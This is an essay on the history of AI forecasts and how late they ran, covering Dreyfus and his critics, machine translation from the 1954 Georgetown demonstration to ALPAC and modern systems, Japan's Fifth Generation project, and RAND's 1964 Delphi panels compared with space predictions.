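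One of Dreyfus's examples was Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not. Another was the print reader, a machine for reading ordinary printed pages. In 1957 one researcher expected it in about two years, and in 1959 the best estimates were five years. By 1963 the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger could foresee machines reading only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus pointed out that a flight to the Moon was still science fiction in 1959, but by 1965 the Moon project was well under way and the print reader was further off than ever.

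Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early collection of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress toward reaching the Moon. This would be true, since a man at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered about one thirteen-millionth of the distance. But he can't reach the Moon by climbing taller trees, so his climbing speed can't be used to predict when he will arrive.

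Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, but it used a method that could eventually reach the Moon. The rocket equation showed that larger rockets of the same type could go much further. AI researchers in 1965 had no such equation, so they could not tell whether a program that solved small puzzles was an early step towards human-level intelligence, like Goddard's rocket, or a dead end, like climbing a tree to reach the Moon. The comparison with tree climbing therefore does not prove that their methods could not have worked.

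Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, made a similar point with fewer assumptions. Researchers had solved many problems in their first year and felt that a working system was close, but those were the easiest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Suppose a team solves 80 of 100 necessary problems in a year. At that rate, it would solve the other 20 in three months. But if those 20 need discoveries, the first year's rate does not predict how long they will take.

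Dreyfus went much further than Bar-Hillel. He argued that people rely on abilities no digital computer could have, such as tolerating ambiguity or noticing a promising area of a chessboard before working through any moves, so language and everyday perception would need a wholly different kind of machine. He was wrong, because digital computers now translate, hold conversations and beat every human chess player. But they use very different methods from those he was criticising, and Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his time. His argument about early success does not depend on his claims about computers, and it has held up better.

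### The replies

Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report, according to Brey. Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), accusing Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert reported that a program had since beaten Dreyfus.

Papert also denied that the field had stagnated, and compared it with aviation. The pioneers of flight built whole aeroplanes, while the engineers designing supersonic airliners each worked on a specialised problem and could not have built an aeroplane alone. By this analogy, an outsider who judged AI researchers only by their finished machines would mistake maturity for failure. But aeroplanes were already flying when their engineers began to specialise, whereas nobody had yet built a machine with general intelligence.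 Researchers may also turn to narrower problems because the original goal has proved too hard.

Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade of computing, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Minsky had been even more optimistic about hardware. In 1961 he thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A Samsung phone that went on sale in 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as a 704, but it did not have human-level intelligence. Papert was right that computing power mattered, but researchers also needed better methods to use it well.

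### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973, and concludes that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Only five of the 65 dated forecasts in the collection he examined came from the first AI scientists before 1971. In 1963 Shannon wrote that the danger of machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future". John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to McCarthy and Minsky in 1961 and remained unconvinced. He asked "how long do we have to wait?" when Minsky offered to bet on what a computer would eventually do.

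Some of the more cautious experts were also too optimistic. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years and another 32% in twenty to fifty years. In total, 59% expected them by 2022.

Muehlhauser also asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have agreed with optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than 40 hours of study, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

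### What the laboratories had to spend

American AI research began with very little money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth summer study, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch machine and some graduate students.

AI funding grew after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up an office for computing research. ARPA became the main sponsor of AI at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie and the Stanford Research Institute, and reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Project MAC, the MIT programme that included Minsky's group, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or roughly $770,000. If each of the other three laboratories received about as much, the four had around $3 million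 a year between them, a thousandth of Apollo's annual budget at its peak.

I. J. Good was one of the few people who guessed what human-level machine intelligence would cost. In 1959 he suggested $100 million for a machine good enough to design a better one. In 1962 he raised this to 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. At $3 million a year, the laboratories would have taken about 17 years to spend $50 million and 170 years to spend $500 million. McCarthy's later figure of 0.3 of a Manhattan Project comes to about $600 million, since the atomic bomb cost around $2 billion. This is close to Good's 1962 figure, but neither man had a list of tasks to price, so the agreement is little evidence that either was right. NASA's planners did have such a list, and their early estimate for Apollo was still too low by a factor of more than three.

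By these guesses, AI had far too little funding to produce human-level machines by 1980. But ARPA had not asked for such machines. It let the laboratories choose their own problems and required few specific results. A thousand times more money would have paid for many more researchers and computers, and might have produced some discoveries earlier. It could not have bought the computing power of the 2010s, and nobody in 1965 could have told ARPA which discoveries to fund.

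### Where the goal stands in December 2026

AI models can now do much of what Simon and Minsky predicted. Working as agents, they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that OpenAI had used AI to settle the field's two big open problems.

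AI models are less dependable at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

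Whether the old predictions have come true depends on their wording. An AI model can read Shakespeare and tell a joke, but greasing a car or having a fight takes a body. Minsky predicted in 1967 that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. A generous judge could say this is now true, which would give his prediction a slip ratio of 2 to 3. Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" has clearly not come true.

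Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has suggested is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

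The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Some of the difference between Legg's and Erdil's forecasts comes from their definitions, because a system could qualify as "Minimal AGI" long before machines took over all human work.

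Legg and Erdil give probabilities, which Simon and Minsky did not, so people will be able to judge their forecasts more fairly. Of these goals, Erdil's full automation is the closest to Simon's. If it arrives in 2040, Simon's 1960 prediction will have taken 80 years instead of 20, a slip ratio of 4, which is about the same as for the chess prediction. If machines can do any human work by the end of 2029, the ratio will be about 3.5.

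## Two state-funded AI programmes with deadlines: machine translation and Japan's Fifth Generation

Nobody had commissioned a thinking machine from the laboratories that missed Simon's and Minsky's dates, so their failure doesn't show whether a government programme with a stated goal would have done better. Two programmes offer a better test. From the mid-1950s American agencies paid for machine translation, whose promoters had promised results within three to five years. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project and gave it ten years. Both programmes had a government sponsor and a practical goal, unlike Simon's prediction of a chess champion, but only the Japanese date was part of an official plan.

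### Sixty sentences and six rules

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed each one in English within six or seven seconds. According to IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), the computer translated more than sixty sentences this way.

The system had a vocabulary of 250 Russian words and six rules. Linguists at Georgetown University had encoded the rules as numbered tags on the dictionary entries. To turn the Russian *gyeneral mayor* into "major general", they gave the first word tag 21 and the second tag 110. When the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules chose between two meanings of a word, or dropped or added words as English required.

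The linguists also chose the sentences. Hutchins lists 65 of them in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Most are short statements about chemistry built on the verbs "prepare", "obtain", "produce" and "determine". "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal" count as two of the 65. The linguists wrote the Russian sentences first, then worked out which tags would produce the right English and where to put them. The demonstration therefore gave no evidence of how the system would handle a text its designers had not seen.

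Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. He warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in important fields of several languages might well be an accomplished fact. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He was assuming the vocabulary could grow 80-fold while the rules grew only 17-fold, and he had no experiment to support that.

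The sponsors wanted Russian translated because of the Cold War. Soviet books, newspapers and technical journals were piling up in the West, and few Americans could read them. Dostert had interpreted for General Eisenhower and set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, so he knew what governments needed from translators. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that worldwide spending on the research rose from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958, half of it in the United States. The number of full-time researchers rose from about three to between 200 and 250.

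### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first of those researchers, came to believe that most of his colleagues were pursuing something unattainable. He had already warned that their early successes were with the easiest problems. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the same survey, Bar-Hillel (1960) tried to prove that the goal was unattainable with a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

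"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Grammar does not help, because both meanings are nouns and both fit the sentence.

The usual way to resolve an ambiguous word was to look at the words around it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had argued that enough of the surrounding text would make a word's meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader but not for a computer. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The neighbouring words are the same, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first sentence and an enclosure in the second. A program that picked the meaning most often found near "inkstand" would get the second sentence wrong.

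A reader knows which kind of pen is meant from the rough sizes of things. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, and no dictionary or grammar contained that fact.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they could not give the machine such knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even this would not be enough, because people know more than they have stored in memory. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. The machine would have to draw such conclusions for itself, and nobody had a serious proposal for making it do so.

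He admitted that sentences like this might be rare in scientific papers, but ordinary ambiguity was common. He estimated that in an average Russian scientific sentence of twenty words, every existing method would leave at least five or six words with several possible English renderings. Even if only four words have three renderings each, the program still has 81 candidate sentences. At most a few of those are right, even though cutting the number from tens of thousands to 81 looks like great progress.

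Bar-Hillel concluded that high-quality translation would always need a human editor, and that researchers should design machines to work with one. He also claimed that no "imaginable" program could work out what "pen" meant in the story. That claim was too strong, since today's AI models routinely resolve sentences of this type. They use something like the encyclopedia he thought absurd, which they acquire by learning from enormous amounts of text. He correctly identified the knowledge that machines lacked, but in 1960 nobody knew how to make them learn it this way.

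### What the committee measured

By 1964 the agencies paying for the research wanted an independent opinion. They set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs, who three years earlier had asked Minsky how long people would have to wait. ALPAC published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

The committee drew on a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Readers of unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After an editor had corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower. In a separate experiment, the psychologist John Carroll asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate the clarity of sentences from one to nine. Three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and three machine translations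 between 4.7 and 5.7. Carroll described a five as a sentence whose general idea the reader can work out "only after considerable study".

Some of the errors were the kind Bar-Hillel had described. Russian has one word for cell and cage, and another for tissue and fabric, so the Air Force's system translated "cells of different tissues" in an article on space biology as "cages of different fabrics".

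Cheap output might still have been worth having, so ALPAC worked out when it would save money. An inexpensive human translation cost $21.60 per thousand Russian words and unedited machine output cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. But each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours to get through the machine version, which cost 80 cents at $10 an hour. The number of readers at which the saving disappears is therefore

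13.97 / 0.80 ≈ 17.5

Human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output when a text had 18 or more readers. At one agency, about 90% of translations went to 175 people. Editing did not solve the problem either, because the Air Force's edited machine translations cost about $36 per thousand words and took 109 days on average.

The committee also doubted that anyone needed machine translation, whereas Apollo's sponsors were always sure they wanted a landing. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

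The committee quoted Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation work at MIT. He was sure that fully automatic translation would come, but said it required basic knowledge that researchers did not have, and "it is anybody's guess how soon this knowledge can be obtained". That is a fair description of a goal limited by research. Experts RAND surveyed in 1964 were bolder, and their median estimate was 1972.

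ALPAC counted about $20 million in government spending over ten years: $11.9 million from the armed forces, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate for American translation research, because much of the Air Force's money probably went on computer equipment.

Pierce proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for research on language with computers, more than translation had received on average. He wanted the agencies to support this research as science, without expecting practical translation from it. They mostly heeded the negative part of his advice, and large-scale American funding for machine translation stopped for some twenty years. The cut was more gradual than its reputation suggests, since Georgetown had received nothing since 1963, Harvard's project ended in 1964,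 and the University of Texas kept going until 1975.

Hutchins also criticises the committee for comparing the clumsy output of 1964 with the smooth sentences of 1954, even though the earlier system had handled only sentences written for it. The committee's assessment of demand, which is less reliable than its measurements, considered only what American officials and scientists needed translated from Russian and ignored companies and other languages.

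### When useful translation arrived

Rough machine translation was already in use when the committee met. By 1963 Georgetown had installed systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather bulletins from English into French, which was possible because forecasters use few words and always in the same senses. Like Dostert's system, these followed rules that people had written by hand. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a revival in the 1980s, still using rule-based methods, before researchers turned to systems built from large collections of text.

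An IBM group made that change at the end of the 1980s. It gave a computer the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and let it estimate from them how words in one language correspond to words in the other. For a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(E) × P(F | E)

The first term is the probability that someone would write E in English, which is higher for fluent sentences. The second is the probability that a translator given E would produce F, which is higher when E is faithful to F. Nobody had to write rules about word order or tag a dictionary. In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical system with neural networks that take in the whole sentence before translating it, and general-purpose language models have since done better.

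Dostert's slip ratio depends on which of these steps counts as keeping his promise.

| What counts as success | Date | Slip ratio (5 years allowed) | Slip ratio (3 years allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough Russian–English output in use at laboratories | 1963 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Reliable translation in one narrow field | 1977 | 5 | 8 |
| Mostly readable translation of general text | 2016 | 12 | 21 |
| Best systems outscore the human translation in expert tests | 2024 | 14 | 23 |

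The promise covered "important functional areas of several languages", which is broader than weather bulletins but narrower than all text. The committee was looking for useful translation of general scientific text without an editor, and 2016 is a reasonable date for that. Using that date, Dostert missed by a much larger factor than Simon did with chess, though partly because his deadline was so short.

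The 2024 results come from the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where expert raters mark the errors in each translation without assuming the human version is correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that a human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three tested in 2024 (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese). The human versions were references made for the test, and between 19% and 42% of their segments contained at least one marked error, so the results do not show that machines are better than the best translators.

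Machines also still make mistakes that a careful person would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,456 difficult items in 109 languages. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all put it into Czech with a word for female nurses. The men's record implies that the nurses are men, and recognising this takes the kind of inference that Bar-Hillel had in mind. The collection is a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because contributors could submit an item only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed on it.

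Machine translation of scientific text, the original customers' main interest, is still not entirely reliable either. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models in a contest on English–Turkish scientific translation were still well behind human experts at keeping to the terminology specialists prefer.

### Japan's ten-year plan

In October 1981 Japanese researchers presented the Fifth Generation project to an international audience in Tokyo. The first four generations of computers were distinguished by their hardware, which was vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large integrated circuits, but the fifth would be distinguished by its abilities. People would talk to it in ordinary language, and it would understand speech and pictures, draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and help to write its own programs. One target was a translation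 system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would translate 90% of a text correctly and leave the rest to a human editor.

MITI's motives were commercial. Japanese companies had grown by making computers compatible with IBM's, and the ministry wanted them to lead instead. In 1982 it opened a research institute in Tokyo called ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi. ICOT started with about 40 researchers on loan, mostly from the large electronics companies, and later grew to about 100.

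The plan had one verifiable target, which was speed. Its designers measured this in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule to a fact. Computers in 1981 performed between 10,000 and 100,000 per second. The new machines were to perform between 100 million and 1 billion, using about a thousand processors in parallel. ICOT divided the work into three stages.

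| Stage | Fiscal years | Government money | Main machine | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | PSI, with one processor | About 30,000 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | Multi-PSI, with 64 processors | A few million |
| Final, including a one-year extension | 1989–92 | ¥24 billion | PIM, in five models with up to 512 processors | More than 100 million |

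The total was about ¥54 billion, or around $400 million.

### What arrived on schedule

The parallel machines were on time. In June 1992, ten years after the institute opened, ICOT showed visitors working models that had reached the lower end of the speed target, though the largest had only about half the planned number of processors. The machines had their own operating system and programming language, and a program running on one of them settled several open questions about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure. The hardware's slip ratio against the ten-year plan is about 1.

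The Fifth Generation project delivered hardly any of what the public had expected. ICOT largely set aside speech and pictures early on. Its language programs could answer questions about short, simple passages but could not hold a conversation, and the translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary never appeared. If we date the arrival of the promised speech and language abilities to the early 2020s, when people could talk to a computer about almost anything, they took about four times as long as planned.

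### The bet on logic programming

Fuchi's group had staked the project on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes down facts and rules and asks a question, and the computer searches for a chain of rules that leads to the answer. In an ordinary program, the programmer has to specify the steps. Logic programming was attractive because one notation could serve for programs, databases and knowledge about the world. It also seemed to suit parallel machines, since different processors could follow different chains at the same time.

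Logic programming could even handle Bar-Hillel's story. Suppose somebody enters three statements:

- A playpen is larger than a toy box.
- A toy box is larger than a writing pen.
- One thing can be inside another only if the second is larger.

The computer can then work out that the box was in the playpen, and it can also do the arithmetic about the chairs. Bar-Hillel had said that no scheme for drawing such conclusions existed, but this was one.

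But somebody still had to enter the statements, and the third one has exceptions. A large blanket can be folded to fit inside a smaller box, and a fault in a pen has no size. Each exception needs another rule, and the rules begin to affect one another. A machine that could apply 100 million rules a second did not help programmers work out which rules to write.

Faster machines could not search much deeper either, for the same reason as in chess. If ten rules could apply at every step, a machine a thousand times as fast could search only three steps deeper.

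Running the programs in parallel also meant giving up automatic search, which had been much of the reason for using logic. When several rules might apply, Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one and goes back to the others if it fails. Hundreds of processors cannot easily do this together, so ICOT's own language, KL1, chose one rule and permanently discarded the rest. This made KL1 practical for parallel computers, but programmers had to write the search themselves.

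Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors improved so fast that companies had little reason to buy specialised logic machines. After 1992, ICOT spent two more years adapting its software to run on standard computers. MITI's next big computing programme included neural networks, which were later used to build machines people could talk to.

### Would Apollo's money have made the difference?

Both programmes cost far less than Apollo's $25.8 billion. The United States spent about 1/1,300 of that sum on machine translation, or 1/2,000 if Hutchins's lower figure is right. The Fifth Generation cost about $1 billion in 2025 money, roughly 1/300 of Apollo's total after the same adjustment. A defender of early AI can reasonably object that the two programmes showed only what small budgets could achieve, and that nobody has shown what a workforce the size of Apollo's, 400,000 people, would have achieved.

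The American case is also a poor test of concentrated funding. The National Science Foundation alone paid for research at thirteen institutions, the armed forces and the CIA had their own projects, and no one had Webb's or Mueller's authority over the whole effort. The agencies' readiness to stop funding showed that political will was weak too.

More money would not have been enough to build a statistical translation system in 1960. Bar-Hillel put the cost of typing text into a computer at up to about half a cent a word. At that price, the roughly 100 million words that a statistical system of around 1990 learned from would have cost about $500,000, which the agencies could have afforded. But no computer of 1960 could have processed that much text, and the sponsors had little reason to try. Even Bar-Hillel, the field's most perceptive critic, advised researchers never to let a machine choose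 a word just because it was the most frequent translation. His advice was sensible at the time, but it pointed away from the statistical methods that later worked.

A programme on Apollo's scale could have ignored such advice and paid for every approach at once, much as NASA pursued several rocket designs. It might then have reached statistical translation some years earlier, perhaps a decade or more, but it seems very unlikely that it could have done so by 1959.

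The Japanese results are harder to blame on money. One ministry funded the whole project for the full ten years, and one institute directed it. The machines were ready on time but the language abilities were not, even though new processors are expensive to design and build. If the budget had been the main obstacle, the machines should have suffered at least as much as the language programs. Engineers at five companies could each build a version of the PIM because they knew what a parallel computer had to do, whereas nobody could have given them a specification for understanding a sentence. The comparison is imperfect, since ICOT put more of its effort into the machines once the other goals began to look difficult. But managers who move their people to the work they know how to do are usually short of ideas for the rest, and with a larger budget they still would not have known what else to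 try.

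## The RAND panels of 1964, which dated both space and automation

The space and AI forecasts compared so far came from different people, in different years and for different reasons. Between June 1963 and January 1964, RAND asked experts in both fields to predict dates, using the same method. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) presents their answers. The study is the closest to a controlled comparison of the two fields, although the controls were loose.

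### Four rounds of questions

Olaf Helmer and his colleagues at RAND had developed the Delphi method because experts who meet in person tend to defer to whoever speaks loudest and dislike abandoning an opinion in front of others. In a Delphi survey, experts answer written questions separately over several rounds, without knowing who else is taking part, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, recalls that RAND had also studied how best to combine the predictions of horse-racing experts. RAND could check those predictions within a day, whereas the 1964 forecasts reached fifty years ahead or more.

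Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people answered each one. The panels overlapped somewhat, because everyone received copies of all the questionnaires and some people answered those meant for other panels.

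Panel members first suggested future developments. In later rounds they named the year by which each had an even chance of arriving. Gordon and Helmer reported the median, or middle, date and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. They asked people whose answers fell outside that range for their reasons, and passed these on to the rest of the panel.

*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) illustrates the process with a machine able to score above 150 on a standard IQ test. The automation panel's first answers ran from 1975 to 2100. In the third round, according to Gordon and Helmer, the median was 1995 and the middle half of the answers lay between 1985 and 2025. In the last round, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. AI models began to do well on such tests only in the 2020s. The third-round range included part of that decade and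 the final range none of it, so the extra round made the panel more confident but less accurate.

Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had changed people's minds. But he and Gordon had also changed the question. The original was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, and in the last round they added that the machine only had to respond to printed questions. The membership changed too. Only four of the 26 people who answered any of the automation questionnaires answered all four, and on the space panel only six of 29 did.

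### The forecasts and the outcomes

Gordon and Helmer plotted most of the medians on charts, in order of date, and printed the exact year for only some of them. Where the table gives a range of years, the limits come from the dated events on either side on the chart. "By 1984" comes from their description of the world in that year. The slip ratios are measured from the start of 1964.

| Panel | Development | Median forecast | Outcome | Slip ratio |
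|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Crewed Moon landing | 1968–1970 | July 1969 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Space | Temporary lunar base, two people for a month | 1970–1984 | Not yet; the longest stay was about three days, in 1972 | At least 3.1 |
| Space | Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | Not yet | At least 3.1 |
| Space | Crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus | By 1984 | Not yet | At least 3.1 |
| Space | Crewed Mars landing | By 1990 | Not yet | At least 2.4 |
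| Science | Automatic translation | 1972 | About 2016 | 6.5 |
| Automation | Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016 | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Automation | Widespread robot services, including housework | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from about 2002 | At least 1.5 |
| Automation | Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s | More than 2 |
| Science | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No commercial power yet | At least 2.8 |

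Some of these ratios depend heavily on what counts as success. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would happen gradually. For example, the panel put household robots in the same item as refuse collectors and sewer inspectors, and a machine that only vacuums floors does far less than a household servant.

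Looking back, Gordon counted fusion and the Mars landing among the study's "big misses" and translation among the forecasts that were on target. Bauman's short RAND review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), also treats translation as a prediction that came true. Neither review compares the forecast date with the date of arrival. If mostly readable translation of general text arrived in 2016, it took 52 years rather than the eight the science panel forecast.

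The Moon landing was the space panel's best-known success, but it was only about five years away, and near events are usually easier to date than distant ones. A fairer comparison is between developments that the panels expected at about the same time. The space panel expected a permanent lunar base by 1984, and the science panel expected fusion power in 1986. Neither has arrived, and their slip ratios, now about 3, are still rising.

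Fusion power and the lunar base are late for different reasons. In 1964 physicists knew from hydrogen bombs that fusion could release enormous amounts of energy, but they did not know how to confine the hot fuel well enough to run a power station. NASA already had a suitable rocket for a lunar base in development and was soon studying the rest of the equipment. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, an office NASA set up in December 1967 considered vehicles for exploring the Moon, a lander for heavier loads, and an uncrewed supply craft that could form a base shelter. But the United States never gave the base a budget and a deadline like Apollo's. The panel also expected nuclear-powered rockets to be coming into use by 1984, but the government cancelled Rover, its programme to develop them, in 1973.

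The space experts were right about the landing, which had a funded programme, but wrong about the base, which had none. Since the physics was the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that known physics is not enough to keep a project on schedule. It is weaker evidence on whether money or political will mattered more, because the base lacked both.

Mars is less clear-cut, because landing people there is also a much harder engineering problem. The National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, calls the journey vastly harder than one to the Moon. It thinks an expedition may have to wait until a major political power decides to go or a billionaire stays interested for long enough. A more recent Delphi forecast put people on Mars in 2020, or 2030 at the latest, which the society considers far too optimistic as well.

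### Why the space experts agreed

Gordon and Helmer found the quartile ranges "remarkably narrow" for space events that the panel expected within fifteen years. They attributed this to a firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep.

The study contains a rough standard for how narrow is remarkable. Across the four panels that dated technical developments, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time to the median, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median is x years away, the middle half of the answers should therefore run from

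2x/3 to 5x/3 years ahead

For a development expected in 2000, 36 years after the study, that means from 1988 to 2024.

The space panel agreed more closely than this rule predicts about the near future, and less closely about later developments. Its median date for crews being able to inspect satellites in orbit was 1970. The rule gives a range of six years, but the actual range was four, from 1970 to 1974. The science panel gave the same median for a simple, cheap and effective contraceptive, with a range of 13 years. For manufacturing rocket fuel on the Moon, the space panel's median was 1990. The rule gives a range of 26 years, but the actual range was 40, from 1980 to 2020.

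The space panel's close agreement about the landing is weak evidence of foresight. In October 1963, while the survey was under way, a NASA schedule put the landing in October 1968. Anyone who had seen it and allowed for a modest delay could have given the panel's answer. A funded schedule was a good basis for a forecast, and the automation panel had none for translation or intelligent machines.

Agreement among the experts could also be misleading. The fifteen years ran to about 1979, well past Apollo's deadline and past anything Congress had funded. The experts seem to have assumed that the programme would continue at the same pace.

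Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel when each weapon would be ready with the existing effort and when it would be ready with a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the experts thought a crash programme would cut the time by at least half. When they then had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme, their answers were about 30% less precise. Some of the uncertainty in their forecasts was therefore about what governments would choose to do.

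The experts may have overestimated what a crash programme could achieve. Webb's letter to Kennedy suggested that such a programme might bring the Moon landing forward by a year, and NASA later doubted even that. But asking for two dates was a good idea. If the space panel had given one date for a lunar base with Apollo's budget continuing and another with it falling, we could now judge its engineering forecast separately from its political one. As it is, the absence of a base could mean that the experts misjudged the work, the politicians, or both.

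### Too much confidence in both fields

The science, automation and space panels also named the year by which they were 90% confident a development would have arrived. This was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance. The median date for fusion power was 22 years ahead, so the usual ratio gives a 90% date about 40 years ahead, in 2004. The same ratio gives 2011 for the IQ machine and 2000 at the latest for a permanent lunar base. None of the three developments had arrived by its date.

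If the experts had judged their uncertainty well, about one development in ten would have missed its 90% date. These three are not a fair sample, because people remember striking failures. Still, a ratio of 1.8 allows little time for a missing discovery or a cancelled programme. Someone who gives fusion an even chance by 1986 and a 90% chance by 2004 assumes that another 18 years would be enough to overcome almost any obstacle.

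Helmer had become even more confident by August 1967. In *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo, he called it "virtually certain" that by 2000 there would be a permanent colony on the Moon and automated translation between languages. He thought people would "almost certainly" have landed on Mars by then, and that competitive fusion power was very probable. When he wrote this, the American committee on machine translation had already published its discouraging report and Apollo's budget had passed its peak.

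The early tests of the Delphi method could not have revealed this problem, because they used questions whose answers could be checked quickly. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that the method worked at least as well for short-range predictions as for general-knowledge questions. Their subjects were students and graduates, and none had to predict when a discovery would be made. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) is more relevant. It describes how researchers returned to people who had contributed to a 1969 Delphi forecast and who could by then see that their predictions had been too optimistic.

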